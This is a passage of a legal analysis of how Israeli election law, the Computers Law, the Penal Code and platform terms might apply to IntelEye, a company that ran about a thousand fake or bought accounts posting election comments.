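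In the same decision, Sohlberg left it to the Knesset to decide whether campaigns had to label AI-generated content. The Knesset then added section 2A2, and the committee published detailed rules on 26 July. *Israel Issues Deepfake Disclosure Rules for Election Campaign Publications* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) describes two symbols, one for wholly or mostly synthetic material and another for substantially altered material. A video has to carry its notice throughout, and an audio clip has to include one at the beginning and end. These rules suit faked recordings much better than typed comments. Labels on the comments would also not have shown readers that one company was behind a thousand accounts.

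Two members of the Knesset had proposed rules aimed directly at bots:

- Mickey Levy's bill of February 2026 would have required political actors to disclose their use of bots. In the last 90 days before an election, it would also have banned them from publishing bot-written propaganda that looked like a person's own opinion. It covered advertising companies, but only those working for a political actor.
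- Eitan Ginzburg's bill of May 2026 would have banned election ads spread through coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Two accounts would have been enough, whether they were real or fake and whether a person or a program ran them. The bill also tripled the maximum prison term to 18 months.

Ginzburg's definition fits IntelEye's operation almost exactly, but the bill kept the existing definition of an election ad. A prosecutor would still have needed to find a political body or a payment behind the posts. So neither bill, as submitted, would have clearly covered a company acting on its own. To cover such a company, the Knesset would have to define the offence by the deception itself and decide how to treat satire, pseudonyms and genuine research.

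### Criminal law without a political client

General criminal law offers a better route. In a 2019 article for a research centre at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *The Prohibition on the use of Bots During Elections*, Wismonsky argued that running bots that pass as real people may violate section 3 of the Computers Law of 1995. The section covers transmitting and storing false information. On Wismonsky's reading, the false information is the speaker's identity, so it doesn't matter whether the comment is true, which side it takes or who ordered it.

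A prosecutor would have to prove that IntelEye knowingly ran accounts that pretended to be people. Sellek has confirmed that agents controlled the accounts, which would help prove much of this. The research defence would probably matter more to the decision whether to prosecute. In a 2016 guideline, Israel's State Attorney tells prosecutors to consider the scale and planning of the deception, the likely damage and the possible uses of the false information. The thousand working accounts and the approaching election would count against IntelEye, but its modest results would help it.

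However, Wismonsky's argument is a legal opinion, not a court ruling, and the article cites no conviction for running political bots. The guideline's typical cases don't include bots either. The police took a view broadly similar to Wismonsky's in October 2026, when they told Turgeman that fake accounts and automated networks can amount to impersonation or forgery, depending on the circumstances.

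Impersonation under section 441 of the Penal Code is narrower because it requires a real victim, so an invented Tel Aviv football fan would not count. Wismonsky knew of no bots that impersonated real people, but the market in stolen accounts makes this more plausible. If any of the accounts IntelEye bought still carried a previous owner's name and photograph, that person might have a complaint.

### Platform terms

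The platforms' rules are the easiest to apply to IntelEye. In 2018, according to Wismonsky, both Facebook and Twitter prohibited automated use of their services. Facebook's terms have also long required people to use their everyday names and forbidden them to transfer an account without permission, so they cover both fake and bought accounts. These rules apply whether or not the client is political, and at any time, not only in the 90 days before an election.

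Platforms can also act without proving anything in court. Facebook reported removing almost 1.3 billion fake accounts in six months around 2018, more than any legal system could have heard case by case. But while a platform can delete accounts and ban their operator, it cannot fine IntelEye under Israeli election law or compel it to name any client. A police investigation might find out whether IntelEye had a client.
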